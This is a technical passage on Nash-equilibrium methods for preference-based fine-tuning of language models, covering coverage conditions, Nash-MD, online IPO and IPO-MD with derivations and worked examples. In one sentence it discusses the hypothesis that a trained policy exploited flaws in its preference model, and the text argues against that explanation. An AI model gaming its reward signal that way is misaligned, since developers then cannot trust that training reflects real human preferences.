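The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all rivals and candidate functions, of a ratio between two errors. The numerator is the candidate's squared error in π*'s win rate against the rival, and the denominator is the candidate's average squared error on pairs like those in the data. C can therefore be finite even if a response is absent from the dataset, provided that the candidate functions generalise to it from similar responses.

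Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small in practice. They cite a 2022 RLHF run in which the trained policy gave responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the probability they had under the reference policy. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, on 15,000 prompts. They conclude that C "probably explodes" and that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy, so they collect more data during training.

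Such large ratios matter less than their size suggests, because two policies can differ by this much and still write answers that a judge would treat alike. In a response of 250 tokens, raising the probability of each token by 10.5% is enough to reach a ratio of e²⁵. The KL penalty also limits the ratio at the equilibrium to e^(1/τ), so it can exceed e²⁵ only if τ is below 0.04. The Gemma measurement is a more serious concern, because developers do train on data from other models, and such data may contain few responses typical of the model being trained.

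Offline training can still improve a model. Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-SFT with offline IPO, using two sampled responses per prompt and labels from a preference model. With τ = 0.1, the trained model beat the starting model in 88% of comparisons judged by the same preference model. They had to average log-probabilities over the length of each response because the loss did not normally converge without averaging. This win rate is against a single opponent, so it does not measure how close the policy is to the equilibrium.

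### What the KL penalty contributes

Later papers drop the pessimism. They fit a preference function, treat it as correct and compute the equilibrium of the resulting regularised game. This approach, called greedy estimation, is safe because of the KL penalty.

Suppose first that the opponent is fixed and that the learner's estimate of each response's win rate is wrong by at most s. These errors change the exponents in the formula for the best response by at most s/τ. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) starts from the identity behind IPO's closed form, which implies that a learner playing π instead of the best response loses τ times the KL divergence of π from the best response. The paper then shows that the divergence between two policies whose exponents differ by at most s/τ is at most (s/τ)²/2. A learner that uses the estimated win rates in the formula therefore loses at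 most s²/(2τ). Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and halving it takes only twice as much data.

In the game, an error also changes the opponent's policy. Let π̂ be the equilibrium under the fitted function p̂. The steps of the uniqueness proof, applied to π̂ and π*, give

τ [ KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂) ] = Σ_y ( π̂(y) − π*(y) ) ( p̂(y ≻ π*) − p(y ≻ π*) )

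A further term, the win rate of the difference π̂ − π* against itself, is zero because p̂(y ≻ y') and p̂(y' ≻ y) sum to 1. Let D be the sum of |π̂(y) − π*(y)| over all responses, and let E be the largest error in any response's win rate against π*. The left side is at least τD² and the right side is at most ED, so D is at most E/τ.

Only errors in comparisons with π* appear in this bound. The learner can be badly wrong about how two poor responses compare and still land close to the equilibrium. These are also exactly the errors that unilateral coverage controls. Under that condition, *Beyond Pessimism* proves that the duality gap is at most a constant times

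(1/τ + 1/τ³) C log(M/δ) / n

Here C measures how far two candidate functions that agree on the data can disagree when one player follows π* and the other deviates. The algorithm no longer needs pessimism, but the theorem still requires coverage, which depends on the unknown equilibrium. The paper also replaces exact computation of the equilibrium with T steps of self-play on the fitted game. The guarantee then holds for the final policy, with an additional error proportional to 1/(τ√T).

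### Coverage of a known policy

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, had already proved a 1/n rate under a different coverage condition. Their proof starts from the fact that the KL penalty keeps the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) at the equilibrium, for any preferences. The same bounds hold for every regularised best response, so data that cover the reference policy also cover, up to a constant, every competing policy the proof needs to consider.

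To bring the shortfall below ε, Wu and colleagues need at least this many comparisons:

(8/τ) ( e^(2/τ) + 4e^(8/τ)/τ² ) C log(M/δ) / ε

In this formula, C is the largest value of π_ref(y) π_ref(y') / (μ₁(y) μ₂(y')), where μ₁ and μ₂ are now the distributions of the first and second responses in each pair. The paper calls this single-policy coverage, but the policy being covered is the reference policy, for both responses. If the reference policy generated the data, C equals 1.

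This result is consistent with the two-population example. If the reference policy in that example sometimes gave y₃, C would be infinite, because the dataset never includes y₃. If the reference policy never gave y₃, the penalty would prevent competing policies from giving it too.

In principle, the usual offline method does determine the regularised equilibrium, but the factor in front of C is enormous unless the penalty is strong. It is about 95,000 for τ = 1 and about 9 × 10²⁰ for τ = 0.2. This factor, rather than the coverage coefficient, now reflects the difficulty of covering rivals.

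Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, also replace the unknown equilibrium with the reference policy. They call the usual unilateral condition circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient to find it. Their condition instead requires data on every way one player could deviate while the others follow their reference policies.

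Their theorem covers games with m players whose payoffs need not sum to a constant. Its bound on the players' combined gain from deviating is proportional to (m/τ) e^(m/τ) C log(M/δ)/n. The exponential again comes from how far the learned policies can be from the reference policies. Unlike Wu and colleagues' condition, the theorem's condition also requires data on responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives, because a deviating player may choose any response.

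The table compares the results, with m = 2 for Chen and Zhang. All assume that the list of candidate functions contains the true one. The definitions of C differ, and some theorems leave out numerical constants, so the last column shows only how strongly each bound depends on τ.

| Result | Data must cover | Error bound falls as | Explicit factor in τ | Value at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | π* against every rival | 1/√n | none | – |
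| *Beyond Pessimism* | π* against every rival | 1/n | 1/τ + 1/τ³ | 130 |
| Wu and colleagues | π_ref against itself | 1/n | (8/τ)(e^(2/τ) + 4e^(8/τ)/τ²) | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Chen and Zhang | π_ref against every rival | 1/n | (2/τ) e^(2/τ) | 2 × 10⁵ |

A bound with a faster rate can still be worse at realistic sample sizes. If the coverage coefficients were equal, Wu and colleagues' bound at τ = 0.2 would drop below Ye and colleagues' only after more than 10⁴⁰ comparisons. These are worst-case upper bounds, and greedy estimation may do far better on real preferences. Still, no theorem here combines a fast rate with a moderate constant and a condition that developers can check.

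A similar exponential can appear even when the opponent stays fixed. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint to IPO. It uses a second set of comparisons, in which judges pick the more costly response, for example the less safe one. The policy maximises its regularised win rate against π_ref, while the probability that its response is the more costly one must stay below a threshold. The method first trains an ordinary IPO policy on quality. It then trains a series of policies with a weight λ on cost, raising λ when the estimated cost is above the threshold and lowering it otherwise, and returns an equal mixture of the policies in this series. The guarantees bound the loss in quality and the violation of the constraint, and they depend on a coverage factor that can reach e^((1+2ρ)/τ), where 2ρ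 is the largest value allowed for λ. Because the opponent is always π_ref, the guarantees do not concern the Nash equilibrium.

### Solving the game over sampled responses

A developer with a fixed preference model can also look for an equilibrium without training the policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and have the preference model compare every pair. They solve the resulting N-by-N game without a KL penalty and sample the answer from the equilibrium distribution. A faster version replaces the exact solution with repeated self-play updates.

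The duality gap is provably at most 3εC for large enough N, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy and C is the largest coverage ratio of any policy, which equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With ten equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.3, and the theorem requires at least 212 samples. For open-ended text, the rarest response is so improbable that the bound is useless.

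No algorithm can improve on the product εC by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof compares a preference model, in which y₁ narrowly beats every other response, with two possible sets of true preferences. In one, y₁ beats y₂ by more than the model predicts, and in the other, y₂ narrowly beats y₁. With K equally likely responses, this pair makes up only 2 of the K² ordered pairs, so the average error is small even though the equilibrium changes completely. The limit for score-based methods is milder and is proportional to the square root of the coverage of one comparison policy.

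The experiments look better than the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, which means 2,016 comparisons, and had a language model judge the chosen answers against reference answers from each dataset. On 100 prompts per dataset, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% for summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. The win rate for summaries matched that of the same model trained with DPO. These win rates are again against one fixed opponent, so they do not measure the duality gap. The method also cannot find good answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Finding those requires changing the policy itself.

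## Nash-MD: mirror descent against a mixed opponent

Nash-MD updates the policy step by step to find the equilibrium of the regularised game. The preference function that defines this game is assumed to be known, for example from a trained preference model. Munos and colleagues based Nash-MD on mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to probability distributions.

### Mirror descent as a multiplicative update

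Ordinary gradient ascent adds a small amount to each probability, which can make some of them negative. Mirror descent uses the KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves in one step. If g(y) is the current value of response y, the next policy maximises

η Σ_y π(y) g(y) − KL(π ‖ π_t)

where π_t is the policy after t steps and η is the step size. This is the RLHF problem again, with π_t in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of τ, so the solution has the same form:

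π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η g(y) )

Each step multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its value, then rescales.

Without the KL penalty towards the reference policy, g(y) is the win rate against the current policy. In the three-response cycle, the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives win rates of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.62. With η = 1, the three factors are 1.79, 1.35 and 1.86, and the new policy is about (0.64, 0.24, 0.11). This update moves the policy further from the uniform equilibrium, raising KL(π* ‖ π) from 0.241 to 0.249, because y₁ still gains probability from beating y₂.

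The penalty changes the value of a response to p(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting this into the update gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) )

The first two factors multiply powers of the current and reference policies' probabilities, forming a geometric mixture of the two policies. This update is online mirror descent on the regularised game. Nash-MD differs only in that it also uses the mixture as the opponent.

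### One step of Nash-MD

Let β = ητ be the mixing weight, the share of the reference policy in the mixture. A step of Nash-MD then has three parts:

1. Form the mixture m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β.
2. Find each response's win rate against it, p(y ≻ m_t).
3. Move from the mixture towards the responses that win: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp( η p(y ≻ m_t) ).

The table shows one step on the three-response cycle, with τ = 0.2 and η = 1, so that β = 0.2.

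| | Current policy π_t | Mixture m_t | Win rate against m_t | Next policy π_{t+1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| y₂ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| y₃ | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Mixing lowers the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.241 to 0.159, and the win-rate update then raises it slightly, to 0.165. All of the improvement comes from mixing because the reference policy is itself the equilibrium in this game. In games where it is not, the win rates are needed to move the policy away from the reference. Online mirror descent would have produced almost the same policy here, (0.59, 0.26, 0.15), so the changed opponent matters more for the proof than for this step.

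The method needs only two models at any time, the current one and the reference. Fictitious play, a classical alternative from 1951, needs all earlier policies because it responds to their average.

### The convergence theorem

Munos and colleagues proved that every step with ητ ≤ 1 satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The proof combines two inequalities. One follows from the definition of the mixture:

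KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ητ [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref) ]

The other describes the multiplicative update that starts from the mixture:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ m_t) + η [ 1/2 − p(π* ≻ m_t) ] + 2η²

The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself. Under online mirror descent, this term would instead be the win rate of m_t against π_t, which need not be 1/2. Adding the two inequalities leaves the term η[1/2 − J(π*, m_t)], where J is the payoff of the regularised game. The equilibrium policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against any opponent, so this term is never positive and we can drop it.

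The 2η² term covers the error from taking a finite step, and it is larger than necessary. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, would reduce it to η²/8, and the actual increase in the worked example was 0.006.

With a constant step size, repeating the inequality T times gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 2η/τ

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) splits the guarantee into a geometric term, which shrinks toward zero during training, and a residual of 2η/τ, which remains however long training lasts. For τ = 0.2, a residual of 0.01 requires η = 0.001. The geometric term then shrinks by only 0.02% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall a hundredfold.

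The residual is partly real, not only a weakness of the proof. If the policy stops changing while the step size stays constant, it is a best response to the mixture, whereas the equilibrium has to be a best response to itself.

A decreasing step size removes the residual. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the bound becomes

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² (T + 1) )

This is last-iterate convergence at a rate of 1/T. Under this schedule the mixing weight is 2/(t + 2), so it starts at 1 and falls towards zero. The first step therefore plays against the reference policy alone, and it produces exactly the policy that offline IPO finds when the reference policy generates the data. Later steps gradually shift the opponent from the reference policy towards the current policy.

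The bound does not depend on how many responses there are or how rare they are. Munos and colleagues contrast this with Shani and colleagues' 2024 analysis of online mirror descent, which also proves last-iterate convergence, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response, which is extremely small for text.

Zhou and colleagues object that the theorem bounds only KL(π* ‖ π_T), and that a bound on the duality gap also needs KL(π_T ‖ π*). But if training starts from the reference policy, the odds between any two responses stay within a factor of e^(1/τ) of their reference values, both under every later policy and at the equilibrium. This limits how much larger the second divergence can be than the first, so the duality gap also goes to zero at rate 1/T, with a larger constant.

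The theorem's assumptions are harder to avoid. It requires the exact win rate of every response against the mixture, so it doesn't cover preference model errors or sampling noise. It also assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind rely on the payoff being concave in the policy's probabilities. The payoff is generally not concave in a neural network's weights.

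### Nash-MD-PG: the version for language models

Nash-MD-PG replaces the exact update with a policy gradient, which estimates from samples how to change the model's weights. For each prompt, the current policy generates a response y and the mixture generates an opponent's response y'. The preference model compares them, and the weights move in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [ p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

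The gradient ∇ log π(y) points towards weights that make y more likely, so the update makes y more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. If y beats y' with probability 0.9, and τ is 0.008 as in the experiments below, the bracket stays positive until y is e⁵⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Subtracting 1/2 makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. If people can judge each pair immediately, their choice (1 for y, 0 for y') can replace p(y ≻ y').

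On average this is the gradient of the regularised payoff against the mixture, with a stop-gradient on the opponent, so the update does not account for how changing π changes the mixture. Nash-MD-PG takes one such gradient step before it forms a new mixture. A more faithful version would hold the mixture fixed for many steps, until the policy had nearly solved the maximisation in Nash-MD, and only then update it.

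The mixing weight β also becomes a separate constant that the developer chooses. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself. Munos and colleagues do not expect the last iterate of such self-play to converge in general, even with exact updates. Calandriello and colleagues proved that the average self-play update is the same as that of IPO trained on pairs from the current policy. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy, so the target is again the offline IPO policy.

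For values in between, training can stop only at a policy that is a best response to its own mixture with the reference:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ m) / τ ), where m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β

Calandriello and colleagues show what this means for the original game. Raising both sides of the first equation to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − β) p(y ≻ m) / τ )

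This is the equilibrium condition for a game with regularisation strength τ/(1 − β), so the mixture is an exact equilibrium of a more strongly regularised game. The trained policy is a best response to the mixture. With τ = 0.2 and β = 0.125, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with regularisation strength 0.229.

A fixed β probably also explains a result from Zhou and colleagues' simulations. They ran Nash-MD with exact updates on random preferences among ten responses, and its duality gap fell steadily before levelling off above zero. They take this as confirmation of the theorem's residual, but they set the mixing weight to 0.125, when the theorem's value in one of the settings (τ = 0.01, η = 0.02) would have been 0.0002. A weight of 0.125 moves the stopping point however small the steps are. Munos and colleagues suggest letting β decay during training, in line with the theory,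 but left this for future work.

### Mixing one token at a time

The geometric mixture is hard to sample from because turning π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β into probabilities requires summing over every possible response. Choosing one of the two models at random and letting it write the whole response samples from an ordinary weighted average of the two distributions instead.

Munos and colleagues instead mix the models at every token. Given the text so far, each model produces logits, the raw scores that determine next-token probabilities. The sampler averages them with weights 1 − β and β, converts the result to probabilities, draws a token and repeats. This requires only a sum over the vocabulary at each position, but it produces a different distribution over whole responses.

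A two-token example shows the difference. The first token is A or B, and the current policy and the reference policy both give each option a probability of 0.5. The second token is C or D. After A, both policies give C and D equal probability. After B, the current policy gives C a probability of 0.9, and the reference policy gives it 0.1. The mixing weight is β = 0.5.

| Response | Current policy | Reference policy | Whole-response mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
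|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| AD | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| BC | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| BD | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

A geometric mixture favours responses to which both models assign high probability. The models assign different probabilities to what follows B, so the true mixture starts with A 62.5% of the time. Token-by-token sampling picks A and B equally often because it chooses the first token before the models' probabilities differ. At the second token, it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the penalty for that difference.

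With β = 0.125 the error is smaller, and the true mixture starts with A 55% of the time. But the errors can multiply over a long text. If one continuation passes through ten disagreements like this and another passes through none, the true mixture gives the second an extra factor of almost 8, which the token-level sampler omits. The two methods agree if the rescaling constants are the same along every path. *PoEM* (2026), which combines several trained models with the same token-by-token rule, treats the rule as an approximation to the distribution over whole responses. Munos and colleagues did not analyse how the difference affects Nash-MD.

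Even the approximate sampler takes a lot of compute, because both models must process every token of the opponent's response. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments. They estimated that the implementation available to them would need around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

### The 2023 summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. Its predictions matched human judgements on about 78% of a test set of clear-cut cases, compared with 76% for a score model of the same size. The policies were smaller models from the same T5X family. They all started from one model trained to imitate good summaries, which also served as the reference policy. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with τ = 0.008 for all the game-based methods.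 The RLHF baseline used the score model and τ = 0.05.

A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how often each policy won.

| Mixing weight β | Against the reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
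| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference as opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison, and none of them won more than 47% of the time against it. One would expect this near an equilibrium, but 13 opponents are far too few to measure the duality gap. The theorem doesn't show that the policy is near an equilibrium either. Even with exact updates and the theorem's decreasing step sizes, the bound on the divergence after 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008 would be about 12.5. The theorem's schedule would also have lowered the mixing weight to 0.125 by step 14 and to 0.0002 by the end.

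The evidence that a little mixing helps is only suggestive. At β = 0.25, the leads over RLHF and self-play are within the margin of error, while the values of β on either side did clearly better. This unevenness suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the margin of error, which covers only the sampling of comparisons. The evidence that large β does poorly is much clearer.

The policy trained with β = 1 scored 0.933 against the reference policy on its own training objective, the preference model's output minus the KL penalty, while the policy with β = 0.125 scored 0.986. Training with β = 1 therefore failed to maximise its objective. This counts against Munos and colleagues' suggestion that the policy did badly because it exploited flaws in the preference model while learning to beat one particular opponent, since such a policy should have scored well on that objective.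 The reason may be that a policy learns little from further wins once it beats its opponent almost every time.

The same paper tested Nash-EMA-PG, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. Its four variants won between 32% and 51% of their comparisons with RLHF, possibly because averaging weights is a poor substitute for mixing the policies' probabilities.

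Munos and colleagues present these results to show that the method works in practice, and do not claim that it is better than RLHF. They trained the two methods with different judges and did not tune the learning rate or training length for each one. Later comparisons in which each method was tuned separately were less favourable to Nash-MD-PG.

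## Online IPO and IPO-MD: drawing the pairs from the current policy

Offline IPO fits a squared loss to fixed pairs, which gives a best response to the source of those pairs. Nash-MD trains the model against a mixed opponent to find an equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues connected these seemingly unrelated methods with one change to IPO, having the model being trained generate both responses in every pair.

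One reason to draw pairs from the current policy is that a fixed dataset leaves part of the policy undetermined. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratios between the policy's probabilities for responses in the data. If μ never produces some response, a policy can minimise either loss and still give that response almost all of its probability. When the pairs are drawn from such a policy, the missing response soon appears, and the judge can compare it with others.

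### The online loss

Online IPO repeats a short loop. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a trained preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. The policy then takes one gradient step on the IPO loss. Because the preference model gives a probability, the loss can weight both possible labels instead of drawing one at random:

p(y ≻ y') ( d − 1/(2τ) )² + p(y' ≻ y) ( −d − 1/(2τ) )²

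Here d = u(y) − u(y'), and u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as before.

The policy now affects the loss in two ways, through d and through the choice of pairs. Online IPO applies a stop-gradient to the choice of pairs, which means it samples them from the current policy and then computes the update as if they were a fixed dataset. Ordinary training code does this by default, since it doesn't differentiate through sampled text.

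A formula for the average loss makes the rest of the analysis easier. The two preference probabilities sum to 1, so expanding the squares gives d² − (2p(y ≻ y') − 1)d/τ + 1/(4τ²). If both responses come independently from μ, the average of d² is twice the variance of u. Swapping y and y' reverses the signs of both d and 2p(y ≻ y') − 1, so the two halves of d contribute equally to the middle term. The average loss is therefore

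L = 2 Var_μ(u) − (4/τ) E_μ[ (p(y ≻ μ) − 1/2) u(y) ] + 1/(4τ²)

### Where training can stop

Suppose online training has stopped at a policy π. This policy must minimise the IPO loss on pairs drawn from itself, or the next update would change it. The closed form of offline IPO gives the minimiser for any μ, and setting μ = π turns it into

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / τ )

This is the Nash equilibrium condition of the regularised preference game, and only one policy satisfies it. Changing the data source alone turns IPO's target from a best response into an equilibrium, even though the original derivation of IPO does not refer to a game.

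The argument assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately and that every response keeps a nonzero probability. If a policy always gives the same answer, it only compares that answer with itself, so d and the gradient are both zero even though the policy may be far from the equilibrium. A language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, but it can come close enough that the gradient almost vanishes.

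### The self-play equivalence

The connection to the game also holds during training. Calandriello and colleagues proved that online IPO moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as self-play, in which the policy improves its regularised payoff against a frozen copy of itself.

With the pairs held fixed, only u depends on the model's weights, and its gradient is ∇log π(y). Differentiating the average loss gives

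∇L = 4 E_μ[ u(y) ∇log π(y) ] − 4 E_μ[u] E_μ[ ∇log π(y) ] − (4/τ) E_μ[ (p(y ≻ μ) − 1/2) ∇log π(y) ]

Now set μ = π. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) under π is Σ_y ∇π(y) = 0. The middle term disappears, leaving

∇L = −(4/τ) E_π[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ u(y) ) ]

For self-play, write π̄ for the frozen copy. The gradient of the payoff is

∇[ p(π ≻ π̄) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] = E_π[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − τ u(y) ) ] − τ E_π[ ∇log π(y) ]

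The last term is zero, and for the same reason subtracting 1/2 inside the first bracket changes nothing. A step down the online IPO loss is therefore 4/τ times a step up the self-play payoff. Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/τ because their calculation counts each pair in only one order. Their code multiplies the loss by τ, so the size of a step no longer grows as τ shrinks.

The two methods differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are. Nash-MD-PG changes the model only through the first response of a pair, while online IPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions. Tiapkin and colleagues describe online IPO's update as a leave-one-out policy gradient with groups of two, in which each response serves as the baseline for the other.

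Calandriello and colleagues prove that using both responses does not increase the variance, under a condition on the policy and the preferences. This result holds even without the condition. Swapping the two responses turns a one-sided estimate into a second one with the same variance, and the IPO estimate is the average of the two, so its variance cannot be higher than theirs. When the condition holds, the variance falls by at least half. The one-sided estimate in this comparison also includes the other response's penalty term, which Nash-MD-PG leaves out, so the result does not show how much online IPO reduces the variance in practice.

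The equivalence concerns the average direction of a single update. It does not guarantee that many such updates lead to the equilibrium.

### A stable point, not a minimum

Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium "the minimiser of the online IPO objective". This is true only if the pairs stay fixed, because other policies can have a lower loss when the pairs change with the policy.

In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.1, for example, u is zero for every response at the uniform equilibrium, and every pair has a loss of 25. The table shows each pair's loss under the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and how often the pair is drawn when sampling from that policy or from the uniform one.

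| Pair | Loss of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Share of its own pairs | Share of uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response twice | 25.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| y₁ and y₂ | 19.94 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| y₁ and y₃ | 42.54 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| y₂ and y₃ | 17.42 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Average loss | | 24.83 | 26.09 |

On uniform pairs, the policy does worse than the equilibrium. On its own pairs, its loss is 0.17 lower, because it rarely generates the pair y₁ and y₃, which it gets badly wrong. The loss is lower still, at about 22.1, for a policy that generates y₁ 80% of the time, y₂ 20% of the time and y₃ almost never. Yet y₃ would beat that policy 74% of the time. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the loss by making the policy avoid responses that expose its weakness.

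*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies the same distinction for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank's forecast that a borrower will default can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

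One of their examples is a biased coin whose probability of heads shifts towards the prediction. The probability is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal prediction is 83%, which raises the actual probability to only 77%. This prediction is further from the actual probability, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

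Online IPO targets the stable point by taking a single gradient step on each new batch, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent. They prove that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss has enough curvature in every direction and the data change smoothly with the model. The IPO loss has almost no curvature for responses that the policy rarely samples, which is why the two points can be so far apart in the cycle.

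The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the optimal point as typically more desirable than the stable point, because it gives the lowest achievable loss. In the preference game, the stable point is more desirable, because the IPO loss is only a means of reaching the equilibrium. A lower loss has no benefit if the policy achieves it by generating easier comparisons.

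### Two methods with the same name

In online IPO, the current policy supplies both the responses that the update changes and the opponents that determine their win rates. Zhou and colleagues separate these roles in a generalised loss. A distribution ρ supplies the pair y and y', while μ supplies a third response, and the judge compares each member of the pair with it. On average, the loss is

E_ρ[ ( u(y) − u(y') − ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) ) / τ )² ]

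*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare several Nash methods. The gradient is the error in the equilibrium condition against opponent μ, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on ρ. As long as ρ covers every response, changing ρ affects the speed and direction of learning but not where learning can stop, which depends on μ.

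Both papers use the name "online IPO" for a version in which ρ is uniform over all responses and only the opponent comes from the current policy. That version is the same as online mirror descent. In Calandriello and colleagues' version, ρ is also the current policy, so the learning signal for a response shrinks as its probability falls.

The difference is visible at the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), again with τ = 0.1. The table's second column gives p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τu(y), the advantage of a response after the penalty. The other columns give the resulting change in each response's logit, omitting the step size and the common factor 4/τ.

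| Response | Advantage after penalty | Logit change, pairs from π | Logit change, uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.02 | 0.025 | −0.001 |
| y₂ | −0.19 | −0.051 | −0.071 |
| y₃ | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.072 |

y₃ has by far the largest advantage, but the policy samples it only 10% of the time. With pairs from the policy, its logit therefore rises by about as much as that of y₁. Uniform pairs correct this, but nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, most of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, and restricting each token to the ten most likely.

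### IPO-MD: both responses from the mixture

IPO-MD uses the mixed opponent from Nash-MD. It draws both responses from the geometric mixture m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β, with a stop-gradient on the sampling, and otherwise uses the same loss as online IPO. It reduces to online IPO at β = 0 and to ordinary IPO with μ = π_ref at β = 1, where both responses come from the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues note that mixing with the source of an existing dataset instead of π_ref would interpolate between online IPO and offline IPO on that dataset. A developer often cannot do this, because computing the mixture requires the source's probabilities, not just its samples.

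Setting μ = m in the offline closed form shows that training can stop only at a best response to the mixture. Nash-MD-PG has the same fixed point, so here too the mixture at that point is the Nash equilibrium for regularisation strength τ/(1 − β). A developer who wants the exact equilibrium for strength τ could train with strength (1 − β)τ and then deploy the mixture, but this requires running two models for every response.

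How far the fixed point moves depends on β. The table uses the three-response cycle with τ = 0.2 and a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), chosen to make the equilibrium less symmetrical.

| β | Trained policy | Mixture | Win rate of y₃ against the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.576, 0.174, 0.250) | (0.576, 0.174, 0.250) | 66% |
| 0.125 | (0.587, 0.158, 0.255) | (0.596, 0.174, 0.230) | 67% |
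| 1 | (0.754, 0.093, 0.153) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 76% |

y₃ beats even the equilibrium policy most of the time, because the penalty keeps that policy close to a reference that favours y₁. A mixing weight of 0.125 barely changes the result, while training against the reference alone produces a policy that is much easier to beat.

Although they share a fixed point, IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG take different routes to it. The average update directions are

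Nash-MD-PG: E_π[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ u(y) ) ]

IPO-MD: (4/τ) E_m[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ ( u(y) − ū ) ) ]

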